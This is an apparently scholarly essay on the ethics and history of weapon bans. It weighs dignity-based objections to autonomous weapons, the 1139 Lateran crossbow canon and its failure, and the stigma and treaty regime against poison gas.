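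The cases suggest that how specific the human decision was matters more than whether a machine does the killing. A commander might choose one man in one building, a trench at dawn, any tank within ten kilometres today, or anyone carrying a rifle in a province this month. These choices lie on a scale with no obvious break. The term "meaningful human control" implies a line somewhere on that scale but doesn't specify where. Heyns would even accept a weapon that needed no human input after it was programmed, if someone had a real opportunity to override it.

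### Whose dignity?

Critics have often answered that the victim is equally dead whatever killed him. A Hellfire missile causes the same wound whether it comes from a helicopter, a piloted drone or an autonomous one. Sparrow replies that a person who sends out an autonomous weapon kills with the whole system rather than by firing a missile, so we should judge that system.

Heyns notes that the law forbids some methods of execution, such as stoning, even though the prisoner dies either way. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because stoning changes how the prisoner dies, while an algorithm changes only who decides. The rule against mutilating corpses is better support, because it shows that the law already recognises wrongs against people who can no longer feel anything. However, it doesn't establish that killing by machine is such a wrong.

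Ariadna Pop (2018), a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, argued on an ICRC blog that the dignity objection to autonomous weapons applies to too much. If dignity rests on our capacity to govern our own lives, then every weapon that kills us violates it. If it rests on humanity's high rank, then perhaps nothing lower should kill us, but a virus or a bear would then also violate our dignity, which seems absurd. A decent reply to the second point is that nobody sends the virus or the bear, whereas a commander who chooses to have people killed by something that cannot understand what a life is worth might insult them.

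Saxon raises several objections to Asaro's view that people deserve a valid reason before anyone takes their lives. Soldiers have always killed without giving reasons, and the law of war does not require them to. Civilians killed in a lawful attack rarely learn why it happened. International courts also treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that murder "in and of itself" is not an outrage upon personal dignity. For Saxon, dignity depends on how and why people are treated, not on who or what treats them.

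His first point may not answer Asaro's argument. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Asaro argues that machines cannot give reasons for what they do. Armies could follow a rule that somebody must have a reason for a killing, which is much weaker than a rule that somebody must explain the reason to the victim. The tribunal's ruling is harder to answer, though it defined a particular crime and did not settle every sense in which a killing can be undignified.

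Saxon thinks that autonomous weapons instead violate the dignity of the living, namely the soldiers and officials who stop exercising judgement. He expects that as battles speed up, people will have fewer occasions to reflect on the use of force and will lose the ability to do it well. Heyns also thinks that a society loses something when machines kill in its name. This concern is closer to honour than to the victim's dignity, and it partly depends on a prediction about human judgement that could be wrong.

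The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey reports, thinks people use the word "dignity" far too freely. In his view, dignity belongs to individuals and protects a few basic rights, including rights against severe humiliation, extreme suffering and being used merely as a means. He doubts that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Many conscripts, however, cannot opt out. Civilians have a stronger claim, because living under unpredictable weapons that only the other side possesses could cause dread comparable to torture. But piloted drones also cause dread, which doctors can measure as a harm.

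Sharkey largely agrees with that last point. She concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Her conclusion weakens the case for a treaty that singles out autonomous weapons, but it doesn't refute the objection to them, since more than one kind of weapon can be wrong.

### An agreement between soldiers

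Skerker and colleagues offer their own version, designed to condemn autonomous weapons without condemning missiles. They first explain why soldiers may kill each other at all. They argue that people have a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, and that armies are among the institutions that protect people's rights. Soldiers on each side can therefore be understood as giving up their right not to be attacked by the other side, as long as the other side follows the rules. The three philosophers call this a martial contract, meaning a model of fair terms between soldiers rather than an actual agreement.

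One can give up a right only to someone who is capable of duties, understands that lives matter and can decide not to use the permission this gives them. A toaster cannot hold a permission, and they argue that a very capable machine that merely behaves as if it understood cannot hold one either, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. The soldier who deploys the machine cannot pass his permission on to it, just as a client who lets her accountant see her finances has not allowed him to send them to another firm.

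This account handles most of the hard cases. A soldier who fires a rifle or a long-range missile does the targeting himself, and one who kills wantonly breaks the terms. It also explains why using an accurate machine to kill a lawful target could wrong him. But it still has the problem of specificity, since a commander who sends a weapon after any tank in a valley seems to have done some of the targeting.

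Another difficulty is that Skerker and colleagues use the same method to argue that civilians must accept some accidental deaths, because this rule best protects what all civilians want. If machines killed fewer civilians, the same reasoning would seem to imply that civilians would agree to the machines. The authors say they want to explain a widespread aversion and do not expect to convince sceptics. One of the three does not find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

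Another account of fair terms holds that soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other at risk. In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Andrew Rebera and Nathan Wood describe this view as contentious but still widely held. On this account, an army that sends machines in place of people upsets the balance of risk. A drone pilot on another continent upsets it just as much, so the argument does not support a special rule against autonomous weapons.

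### Is the word too vague?

Critics have long scorned the concept of dignity. Schopenhauer called talk of the dignity of man the shibboleth of "empty-headed moralists", and Steven Pinker has called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion". Pop recommends leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means. Its defenders also use the term inconsistently. They say that the concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody can take dignity away.

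Philosophers usually distinguish two senses of dignity. One is a status that every human being always has and that grounds human rights. The other is a person's standing or self-respect, which other people can damage. The objection to autonomous weapons relies mostly on the first, because a soldier killed in an instant has no time to feel humiliated. The objection is that the people who killed him ignored his status as a human being.

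Defenders can answer that the law of war is full of vague words, yet nobody proposes to drop the rules that use them. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey pointed out that there is no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, relies on notions such as common sense, good faith and the "reasonable military commander".

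This reply is partly right. Vague words are usable when people agree about the clear cases, as they do that a sleeping child is a civilian and that torture, slavery and rape violate dignity. Critics who want to abolish the concept therefore go too far. But killing a lawful target with an accurate machine is a disputed case, and campaigners who treat dignity as self-explanatory still need one of the arguments above to show that such a killing violates it.

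### Fifty deaths or a hundred

Suppose an army has to take a town. Its soldiers would kill 100 civilians, and autonomous weapons would kill 50. The same number of enemy fighters would die either way. Does the dignity objection still rule out using the machines?

On an absolute view of dignity, autonomous weapons are wrong even if they would save lives. Rosert and Sauer are committed to this view because they claim that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself. Heyns asks whether defenders of human rights would really give up life-saving technology for something as vague as dignity, and he answers that they should. He points out that we forbid torture even where it might save lives, and limit mass surveillance even where it might stop a bomb. He also denies that the choice is simply between civilians' lives and enemy soldiers' dignity, since machines will still make errors and there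 may be nobody to hold responsible for them.

One weakness of the comparison with torture is that a government that refuses to torture a suspect may fail to stop a bomb somebody else planted, whereas an army that refuses to use the machines kills the additional 50 civilians itself. The usual defence of absolute rules is that we are more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to prevent, so it does not support refusing the machines. An absolutist could consistently say that the army should not attack at all, but Sparrow wants principles that can guide fighting and don't just prohibit war, and proportionality may permit the attack.

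Sparrow has a different reason for resisting comparisons of civilian deaths. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by pointing out that other armies usually kill three. He argues that we may demand perfect compliance from soldiers because they are able to comply. But this argument concerns wrongful killings, and many of the deaths in the town could be lawful accidents. A commander who knows that his troops will break the rules also has weak grounds for insisting that they could obey them.

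Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow calls any such consent coerced, because people who did nothing to cause a war must choose between two dangers. He is right that their preference doesn't justify attacking them, but it still matters to the narrower question of which attack would be worse, since they are the people who would die.

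A threshold view treats the prohibition as binding until the consequences of obeying it become too bad. It fits what many people think about lying or torture, but someone has to decide where the threshold lies and what counts towards it. Suppose the threshold is 500 lives saved. Taking one town with machines instead of soldiers would save 50, which is below the threshold, so the army must use soldiers. Across ten such towns, machines would save 500, so the rule would permit them for the campaign as a whole while forbidding them in each battle. Counting by campaign removes the contradiction, but then a commander cannot tell whether his own attack is permissible without knowing about all the others.

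Kahn weighs dignity alongside other considerations and argues that it sometimes requires using the machines. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position using either the only available company, which will probably attack civilians, or very accurate machines. Kahn says that civilians have dignity too, and that an attacker who ignores their choice not to fight violates it. He grants for the sake of argument that killing enemy soldiers by machine expresses contempt for them. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which concerns our ability to live self-directed lives at all, from non-basic dignity, and classes this contempt as an offense against the non-basic kind. He holds that protecting basic dignity comes first. He reaches the same conclusion even if the available soldiers are law-abiding and the machines are merely better.

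Kahn admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically". He doesn't mention that if protecting civilians almost always comes first, machines that killed 99 civilians would be preferable to soldiers who killed 100, and the insult to enemy soldiers would matter only when the numbers were equal. A more even weighing would put dignity first only when the difference in civilian deaths was small.

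Heyns's reasoning is less absolute than his conclusion, because before he turns to torture he says that we have to compare the two options in "a judgement call about all the costs and benefits involved". I think that kind of weighing gives the better answer in the case of the town. Fifty people would die so that enemy soldiers could be killed by people rather than by machines, and none of the arguments for the objection shows that the difference matters that much to the soldiers. The choice may be rare, though, and would arise mainly where jamming prevented a person with equally good sensors from picking the targets.

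### The airliner ruling

German law provides the clearest example of dignity outweighing the number of lives saved. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on 15 February 2006. According to Heyns, the court held, among other things, that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the people on board, even though it might save those in the building below. The first article of the Basic Law calls human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it.

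Heyns sees the same fault in the German legislation and in autonomous weapons, because in both cases people decide in advance, based on a hypothetical case, that a category of human beings may be killed. The ruling shows that a court can put dignity ahead of minimizing deaths and that a modern state can function under such a ruling. This counters the criticism that dignity is too vague a concept for judges to apply.

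The ruling doesn't carry over easily to the town, though. The passengers had done nothing to make themselves targets, whereas the dignity objection to accurate weapons mainly concerns soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill. The German state would also have killed some innocent people to save others from terrorists, while the army attacking the town kills civilians whichever method it chooses. If anything, the ruling protects people like those civilians.

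Few other legal systems give dignity such force. Heyns notes that the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right and that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights mentions it only in passing. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does guarantee it, so he bases his argument on that treaty. The jurist Georg Nolte asked in the title of a critical essay whether the German court had taken a *Sonderweg*, or special path.

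### Soldiers and suspects

Human rights law already requires police to consider each person individually before killing them. An officer may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, when nothing else will work, and must leave the decision to the last possible moment. A police robot that shot anyone holding a gun would break this rule even if everyone it shot was dangerous, because nobody would have judged that killing each person was necessary at that moment. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death sentence fits such a machine well.

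In combat, the law lets a commander attack people because they are enemy soldiers, without asking whether each one is a threat, so a weapon that kills by category does what the law already lets gunners do. Heyns's argument from individual consideration therefore loses most of its force on the battlefield, and his argument about mercy would forbid artillery as well. Johnson and Axinn's argument needs an explanation of when a program, rather than its user, does the killing.

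A reduced form of Asaro's argument survives, in which a person must decide on each attack, and the decision must be specific enough to count as a decision. That would rule out a weapon sent to roam a province for a month looking for armed men, but it would allow Heyns's weapon in the building. The martial contract supports a similar limit for anyone who accepts its account of why soldiers may kill. Sparrow's argument from convention also applies to combat and can be grounds for condemning even a tightly restricted weapon, but only as long as most people still find such killing contemptuous.

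## Did the medieval crossbow ban rest on honour, and did anyone obey it?

People thought some ways of killing were contemptible long before killer robots, and the medieval ban on the crossbow is a popular example. The surviving text gives little support to the familiar story that the Church outlawed the weapon because knights found it shameful that a commoner with little training could shoot a nobleman from a distance. If that story were right, the crossbow ban would be an early ban based on honour, and its failure would count against honour as a ground for banning weapons.

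### What the council forbade

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II met at least five hundred churchmen at the Lateran basilica in Rome to repair the Church after eight years in which two men had claimed to be pope. This Second Lateran Council issued thirty rules, or canons, mostly on matters such as the sale of Church offices and the marriages of priests. In Canon 29, a single sentence, the council forbids the use of the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers against "Christians and Catholics" and describes it as "hateful to God", as translated in the Catholic broadcaster EWTN's *History and Text*. The penalty is anathema, a solemn form of excommunication.

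The council banned the ordinary bow along with the crossbow, and it left Christians free to shoot non-Christians. Its canon does not mention knights, rank, dishonour or the wounds that bolts and arrows make. No record of the discussion survives, so historians must infer the reason from the wording, the other canons, and how Church lawyers later interpreted the rule.

Translators disagree about which weapons the council meant. H. J. Schroeder's 1937 version, in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, has "slingers and archers". Una Voce Canada's *The Second General Council of the Lateran* (2017), a chapter from a history of the Church's councils, treats the canon as a ban on catapults. The Latin word *ballistarii* is ambiguous because a *ballista* could be a siege engine or a crossbow. It most likely means crossbowmen here, since King John's clerks used it that way in Magna Carta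 and the Church lawyers who commented on the canon discussed bows and crossbows.

### Knights, contests or peace?

In the popular version of the honour reading, found on uCatholic, the crossbow was the original "weapon of mass destruction" and threatened the social order because it let peasants defeat nobles. Some historians have a more careful version. In *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a study of the ban in medieval Church thought, Daniel Marek (2023) notes that many archers and crossbowmen were low-born mercenaries who ignored the knights' rules and often turned to robbery. Church reformers wanted knights as allies in keeping order, and knights found archers hard to fight.

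Marek treats mercenaries as part of the background to the ban but doubts that they were the reason for it, because the council of 1139 never mentioned them. Forty years later the Third Lateran Council did condemn mercenary bands, treating them like heretics. The churchmen of 1139 were also willing to offend knights. Their Canon 14 condemns tournaments, where knights showed off their strength and daring, and denies a church burial to anyone who dies in one.

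The penalty doesn't suggest an offence against honour either. The historian Robert Stacey writes in *The Age of Chivalry* that earlier Church councils had ordered noble offenders to give up the belt that marked them as warriors. In 1066 William the Conqueror expelled a knight from his forces for striking King Harold's dead body with a sword. Both penalties took away a man's standing as a fighter. The council of 1139 instead threatened archers with anathema, which it also used against people who assaulted a priest and against cathedral clergy who kept monks out of the election of a bishop.

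The best medieval evidence that people thought the crossbow dishonourable comes from the French chronicler William the Breton. As quoted in Ralph Payne-Gallwey's *The Crossbow*, an old popular history, he wrote that Richard I of England died by the crossbow, "which the English account dishonourable". William was born about thirty years after the council, and Richard had done more than anyone to spread the weapon. William's remark suggests that some people looked down on the crossbow by the early thirteenth century, but it is poor evidence of what the council was thinking in 1139.

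Another reading is that the weapon's deadliness horrified the clergy. The word "murderous" fits this, and so does the reaction of the Byzantine Greeks, who according to Marek gave the crusaders' crossbow a diabolical name. But by 1139 the crossbow had been back in European warfare for about a century, and the bow had never gone out of use. As far as we know, no one at the council compared arrow wounds with those from a lance or an axe. A harm-based objection in the modern sense should also have covered Muslims, who suffered the same wounds as Christians.

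Schroeder tentatively suggested that the canon was about a kind of tournament in which people shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager, but little supports this reading. The council had already dealt with tournaments fifteen canons earlier, and this canon forbade shooting "against Christians", an odd way to describe a contest at a target. The medieval lawyers Marek discusses all took the canon to be about war.

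The remaining explanation, the Church's peace legislation, fits best. From the late tenth century, bishops in France tried to restrain local warlords through the Peace of God, which protected people such as peasants and clergy, and the Truce of God, which banned fighting on certain days. The 1139 council renewed both. Canon 11 orders that priests, monks, pilgrims, merchants and peasants be left in peace at all times, along with their plough animals and sheep. Canon 12 forbids fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning every week, and throughout the seasons around Christmas and Easter. The historian Matthew Strickland, in a passage quoted on the question-and-answer site History Stack Exchange, reads canon 29 as extending these rules to weapons that killed large numbers of Christian warriors. Marek similarly concludes that the main aim was to limit war itself.

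This reading explains why the ban protected only Christians. The popes wanted to stop Christians fighting one another and were sending knights to fight Muslims instead. Pope Urban II, who launched the First Crusade in 1095, had already forbidden the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097. But the reading is an inference, and Canon 29 is nowhere near the peace canons. It comes between a rule about electing bishops and one that cancels the rival pope's acts.

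If the peace reading is right, the ban was meant to reduce bloodshed, which makes it closer to a harm-based objection than to an honour-based one. But the council's stated ground was that the practice offended God, and churchmen of the time thought about killing mainly as sin. Marek cites an English synod of 1076 that set a year of penance for a soldier who had killed and three periods of forty days for archers, presumably because an archer could not tell whom his arrows had killed. The synod was concerned with the archer's soul, not his reputation among fighters.

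### How lawyers narrowed the ban

Gratian, who compiled the standard textbook of Church law soon after the council, included many of its canons but left out the crossbow ban. The ban entered the main collections only in 1234, ninety-five years after the council, when Raymond of Peñafort, a Dominican lawyer, included it in the official collection issued by Pope Gregory IX. From then on it was part of the Church's criminal law.

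By then lawyers were arguing over the ban's scope. They generally agreed that Christians could shoot infidels and heretics, but disagreed about wars between Christians. Marek lists four commentators, including Raymond, who read the ban literally and applied it even to a just war, meaning one that a lawful ruler fought for a proper cause such as self-defence or the recovery of stolen property. Others held that any means was allowed in a just war. Raymond reported their arguments in his handbook for priests hearing confessions, and by the end of the century John of Freiburg had adopted their view in his commentary on it. The leading canonist Henry of Susa, known as Hostiensis, also took the permissive view. He added that a pope could tolerate especially deadly weapons without guilt as long as he did not directly order their use.

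Under the permissive view, the ban applied only to unjust wars and so had almost no effect. The Church already condemned those wars, so using a crossbow in one only added a further offence. In practice, the rulers who hired crossbowmen also decided whether their own cause was just, and few kings concluded that it was unjust.

These lawyers disputed where the rule applied, and none argued that the council had made a mistake. Scholars of international norms usually consider this the less dangerous kind of challenge, but here it destroyed the rule, because the exception grew to cover nearly every war that anyone would admit to fighting. Rulers therefore had no need to deny using the weapon or to apologise for it.

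### Did anyone obey?

Conrad III of Germany is the only ruler reputed to have obeyed the ban. According to a 1961 magazine article, he kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years and tried to persuade other rulers to do the same. Contributors to History Stack Exchange traced the story to that article and to a shorter version in a modern encyclopedia, but none of them cited a twelfth-century source. In the story, Conrad also gave up only crossbows, although the canon forbade bows too.

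Payne-Gallwey thought the decrees had made crossbows less popular in England until Richard I revived them. His source for the revival is a chronicle attributed to John Brompton, who was an abbot in 1437, more than two centuries after Richard's death. William the Breton, who lived much closer to events, wrote that Richard introduced the crossbow to France, which suggests that the French had simply not used it much before. Strickland finds that English and Norman commanders ignored the ban throughout and kept archers and crossbowmen as a regular part of their armies.

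There is strong evidence that crossbows were used after 1200. David Bachrach's study of English royal accounts, reported in *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013), found at least six crossbow workshops under King John and orders for just under 200,000 bolts in 1211 alone. Marek's continental examples include a league of Italian cities that agreed in 1231 to raise 1,500 crossbowmen, and Philip IV of France, who ordered 2,000 crossbows for a war in Aquitaine in 1295.

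Stacey writes that the papacy also hired hundreds of crossbowmen for its wars against the emperor Frederick II, who was a Christian. In 1239, according to Marek, Pope Gregory IX accepted the service of forty knights and ten mounted crossbowmen from Count Raymond VII. Gregory had put the ban into Church law five years earlier. He had a possible excuse, since he excommunicated Frederick in 1239 and the lawyers allowed the weapon against enemies of the faith. But if he could get round the ban so easily, it was not going to restrain anyone else.

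Some accounts treat Magna Carta as a second ban on the crossbow, and one History Stack Exchange contributor does so citing an encyclopedia. In clause 51, as The Magna Carta Project translates it, King John promises to remove from the kingdom all foreign knights, crossbowmen, serjeants and mercenaries who had come with horses and arms to harm it. The barons' draft, which the project publishes as *Article 41*, makes the same demand and adds *routiers*, or roving mercenaries. The barons were objecting to the king's foreign troops, and both lists put knights first. If the barons had thought the crossbow beneath a gentleman, this would have been an obvious place to complain about it. Two years later, according to Payne-Gallwey, the army that relieved Lincoln in the civil war had 400 knights and 317 crossbowmen.

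By the end of the Middle Ages, the authorities were encouraging people to practise with the forbidden weapons. An English statute of 1389 told servants and labourers to give up football and dice and practise archery on Sundays and feast days. In Flanders, crossbowmen formed guilds under the patronage of St George and archers under St Sebastian, with clergy to minister to them. Stacey dates the end of the Church's effort to distinguish between weapons to the fourteenth century, when gunpowder arrived.

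### Who could have enforced it?

The council included means of enforcement in some of its other canons. Under canon 12, a man who broke the Truce of God got three warnings, after which his bishop had to excommunicate him and write to the neighbouring bishops, who had to uphold the sentence. A bishop who was half-hearted about this could lose his position. Under the canons on arson, a bishop who relaxed the rule had to pay for the damage and step down for a year. Canon 29, the crossbow ban, has no such provisions. According to Marek, the lawyer Huguccio held that even its anathema did not take effect until a judge pronounced it, so a bishop would have had to pronounce it against his own king's army and then against the opposing one.

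The exception for non-Christians made the ban even harder to enforce. Crusaders needed crossbows, and the garrison of Safed in the Holy Land had 300 crossbowmen in 1250. Workshops could therefore lawfully make the weapon, merchants could sell it and soldiers could train with it, and the Church could object only when someone used it against a Christian.

Crossbows also stayed in use because they were especially useful in sieges and rulers could hire trained crossbowmen from places such as Genoa and Pisa. Mercenaries were politically attractive too, because they wanted wages and had no claim to influence at court.

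The crossbow's usefulness cannot fully explain why the ban on it failed, because the ban on tournaments failed too, and kings could have given those up without military loss. The Church repeated the tournament ban with harsher penalties in 1215 and 1245, but according to Schroeder tournaments only became more popular and lasted until the middle of the sixteenth century. Knights ignored both bans, which suggests that the Church had little power over how fighting men behaved, whatever reasons it gave. Orderic Vitalis, a monk and chronicler of the time, doubted that the council's decrees would have much effect.

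The crossbow ban is therefore weak evidence about whether honour-based bans last. It probably didn't rest on honour, and it would probably have failed whatever its basis, because it was unenforced, had a huge exception and covered a very useful weapon.

### Where knightly honour did set limits

Knights did have a code, and people sometimes enforced its rules. Stacey describes the later medieval laws of war as almost entirely secular rules that grew out of knightly custom and that courts in England and France applied to disputes. The most important rule was that a knight should, if possible, capture another knight for ransom instead of killing him.

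These rules governed conduct between people of the same rank, covering prisoners, ransoms and the division of plunder. Stacey credits the Church, not the knights, with the attempts to ban weapons. The rules gave commoners no protection. Knights could massacre armed peasants and townsmen at will, so a captured crossbowman had no claim to the mercy a captured knight could expect.

Even nobles followed the code partly out of self-interest. They could ransom prisoners, and a knight who gave no quarter could expect none. A ruler who preferred killing his enemies to ransoming them could suspend the code by raising a red banner, which signalled that his army would take no prisoners. Henry III's army advanced under a red dragon banner when it lost to the rebel Simon de Montfort at Lewes in 1264. The king's son Edward fought on the same terms when he defeated de Montfort at Evesham the next year,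 and his men killed de Montfort and mutilated the body. Two centuries earlier, William the Conqueror had expelled a knight from his army for striking a dead king once.

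## Why has poison gas stayed forbidden when shells killed a larger share of their victims?

European writers on war condemned poison long before gas shells existed. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that natural law allowed poisoning an enemy who deserved to die, but that the nations of Europe had long since agreed not to do it. He suspected that kings had started the rule, because guards could protect them from swords but not from poison. Under the Union army's 1863 code, adopted during the American Civil War, poison was "wholly excluded from modern warfare", and anyone who used it put himself outside the law of war.

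In 1874, governments meeting at Brussels drafted a declaration on the general laws of war that banned poison separately from cruel weapons. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* quotes one clause against "poison or poisoned weapons" and another against arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". The declaration never came into force, but the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 kept both clauses. A commander accused of using poison therefore could not defend himself by showing that his victims had suffered little.

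The Hague conference also adopted a declaration against a weapon that no army yet had. The signatories agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate and the most famous naval strategist of his day, refused to support it. *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) examines his part in the conference.

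Mahan pointed out that nobody had tested gas shells, so nobody could know whether they were more or less merciful than existing weapons. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too. He also thought it "illogical, and not demonstrably humane" to worry about choking men with gas when everyone accepted torpedoing a warship at midnight and leaving several hundred sailors to drown. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, recorded the reply that an army could fire gas shells into towns and kill great numbers of women and children, whereas torpedoes were for use against warships.

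Both sides were arguing about harm, and neither had any evidence. The United States did not sign, and Britain held out until 1907.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders said that the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles did not cover cylinders, and that the French had used gas first, meaning tear gas. They disputed how the rule applied without calling it a mistake, but they were also exploiting its wording. Within months the British and French were using chlorine as well.

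### What the casualty figures show

The US Army's medical records allow the clearest comparison between gas and other weapons, because the same hospitals treated both kinds of casualty.

| American soldiers in hospital | Admitted | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 70,552 | 1,221 | 1.7% |
| Bullets, shells and other weapons | 153,537 | 12,470 | 8.1% |

Counting the men who died before reaching a hospital widens the gap. Gas killed about 200 Americans on the battlefield, while other weapons killed more than 30,000. In total, about 2 per cent of gas casualties died, compared with roughly a quarter of casualties from other weapons.

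British figures are similar. According to Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War*, Brigadier General Charles Foulkes, who had commanded Britain's gas troops, counted 181,053 British gas casualties, of whom 6,109, or about 3.4 per cent, died. For all armies together, the same page gives 91,198 deaths and another 1.2 million men in hospital, a death rate of about 7 per cent. Russia, whose soldiers got effective masks late, suffered 56,000 of these deaths. The Russian numbers are the least reliable, but they suggest that gas was relatively mild mainly for men who had masks and knew how to use them.

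The figures leave out much of the harm gas did. Foulkes admitted that his total did not include men who died of gas poisoning after the war, and many survivors lived with damaged lungs or eyes. If gas drove a soldier out of a dugout and a shell then killed him, he counts as a shell casualty. Mustard gas also contaminated the ground. According to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it burned any exposed skin and could injure men who touched it days after an attack.

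Casualty figures do not measure fear. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) puts deaths at under 5 per cent of the men exposed, yet notes that gas moved artists such as John Singer Sargent and Wilfred Owen in a way that artillery did not. It attributes the terror partly to the novelty of gas. Gas also attacked a man's breathing, and he could protect himself only by getting a mask on in time.

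### Haldane's defence of gas

The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane took the figures as conclusive evidence in favour of gas. He had served as a bombing officer in the war and had helped test respirators. In his short book *Callinicus: A Defence of Chemical Warfare* (1925), he claimed that gas could become "the least cruel and the most effective of all methods of fighting" (quoted in The Spectator's *This Week's Books*, 1925).

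Haldane based his case mostly on mustard gas. The Press (1925), a New Zealand newspaper, reported his figures as 150,000 British casualties, of whom one in forty died and far fewer than that were permanently disabled. *Reconsidering Poison Gas as a Weapon*, from Old Magazine Articles, reports that shells killed one man for every three they put out of action. Haldane concluded that an army using mustard gas on the largest scale would win sooner, with less loss of life and property. He also thought the Hague declaration was absurd because it banned tear gas shells, which he called the most humane weapon ever invented, but allowed armies to release lethal gas from cylinders.

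Haldane thought the moral objection to gas was a remnant of knightly prejudice. He compared his opponents to the Chevalier Bayard, a French knight who treated captured knights and bowmen courteously but put captured musketeers to death. He believed people objected to gas because it was a new way of killing that broke fighters' habits, and had persuaded themselves that they were objecting to cruelty.

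But his plan for using the gas undermines the comparison. According to The Press, he wanted artillery to spray a wide area with mustard gas, wait two days for the blisters to develop, and then send in an attack behind the usual high-explosive barrage. He wanted to support the tanks with black soldiers, whom he wrongly believed to be largely immune to the gas. Men disabled by the gas would then have to face the shells as well, so the one-in-forty figure is a poor guide to how many would survive the battle.

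Haldane's figures were also for soldiers with masks. By 1925 people were imagining aircraft dropping gas on cities, where nobody had protection. Governments took the danger seriously, and Britain issued some 38 million masks to civilians before the Second World War.

Few readers agreed with him. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called *Callinicus* "a gruesome book", and *Modern Warfare*, another press report of the time, quotes the Times as saying his conclusions ran "directly counter to current opinion". Less than six months after *Callinicus* was published, governments signed a treaty against gas warfare. But the claim that gas was humane helped supporters of gas in Washington. The chemical industry, veterans' groups and the army's Chemical Warfare Service lobbied against the treaty, and the Senate set it aside in 1926. The United States did not join until 1975.

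### How gas came to seem uncivilised

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* gives the most influential explanation of why Haldane lost the argument. It traces the moral arguments about gas from the Hague conferences to the treaty of 1993. Price thinks that governments built up the stigma over decades, with chance playing a large part, and that the horror of gas doesn't follow from what it does to the body.

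One accident that helped keep gas forbidden was the timing of the Hague declaration. Because diplomats had singled out gas before anyone could use it, armies in 1915 had to justify it in a way they never had to justify the tank. Another, in Price's account, was lobbying by American chemical companies. They wanted protection from foreign competitors, so they exaggerated how devastating the next gas war would be, which frightened the public about the weapon they were promoting.

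Diplomats also made the rejection of gas a mark of civilisation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeats a phrase from an earlier, failed treaty, that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned gas. A government that used gas therefore risked its standing. Price also notes a less attractive side of this idea. Critics whose own governments kept nuclear weapons condemned the chemical weapons acquired by poorer countries as the "poor man's bomb".

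In Price's view, repeated non-use then strengthened the stigma against gas. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* reports his argument that the public never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas the way it did to pictures of civilians killed by bombs.

One criticism is that people may have a deeper aversion to poison than Price allows. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggested that it was rooted in human chromosomes. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, call this implausible, and a genetic aversion would not easily explain why so many armies took up gas in 1915. It is harder to dismiss the milder idea that people are quick to see poison as treacherous, even if that feeling doesn't decide what governments do. Diplomats seeking a ban could then have appealed to that feeling.

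Another criticism is that gas may not have been very useful. It depended on the wind, it contaminated ground that the attacker wanted to cross, and good masks removed most of its effect. Price and Nina Tannenwald reply that military staffs never agreed on this and often judged gas favourably. That shows gas was not worthless, but a government gives up much less by renouncing a weapon of doubtful value than by renouncing artillery.

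Price's method also makes it hard to say how much the stigma mattered. He can show how people came to regard gas as uncivilised, but to show that this restrained anyone, he needs cases where gas would have been militarily useful and nothing else prevented its use. There are some possible cases in the Second World War.

### A ban on using it first

The Geneva Protocol was weaker than its language suggests. It prohibited the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations that bound them only towards other parties, and no longer towards an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rule. In effect, they promised not to use gas first and kept stockpiles so they could retaliate.

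The Protocol also had no inspectors or penalties, and it applied only in war between states that had joined. Governments disagreed about what counted as gas. The United States used tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam and argued that the Protocol did not cover it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, closed most of these gaps. Its members promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which rules out using them in retaliation or against a state's own people. They also may not develop, make or keep such weapons, or use tear gas as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, inspects their declared sites. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) announced that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July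 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in amounts that fit that purpose. A chemist therefore can't escape the ban by inventing a new toxic substance. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces its first complete version to the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934.

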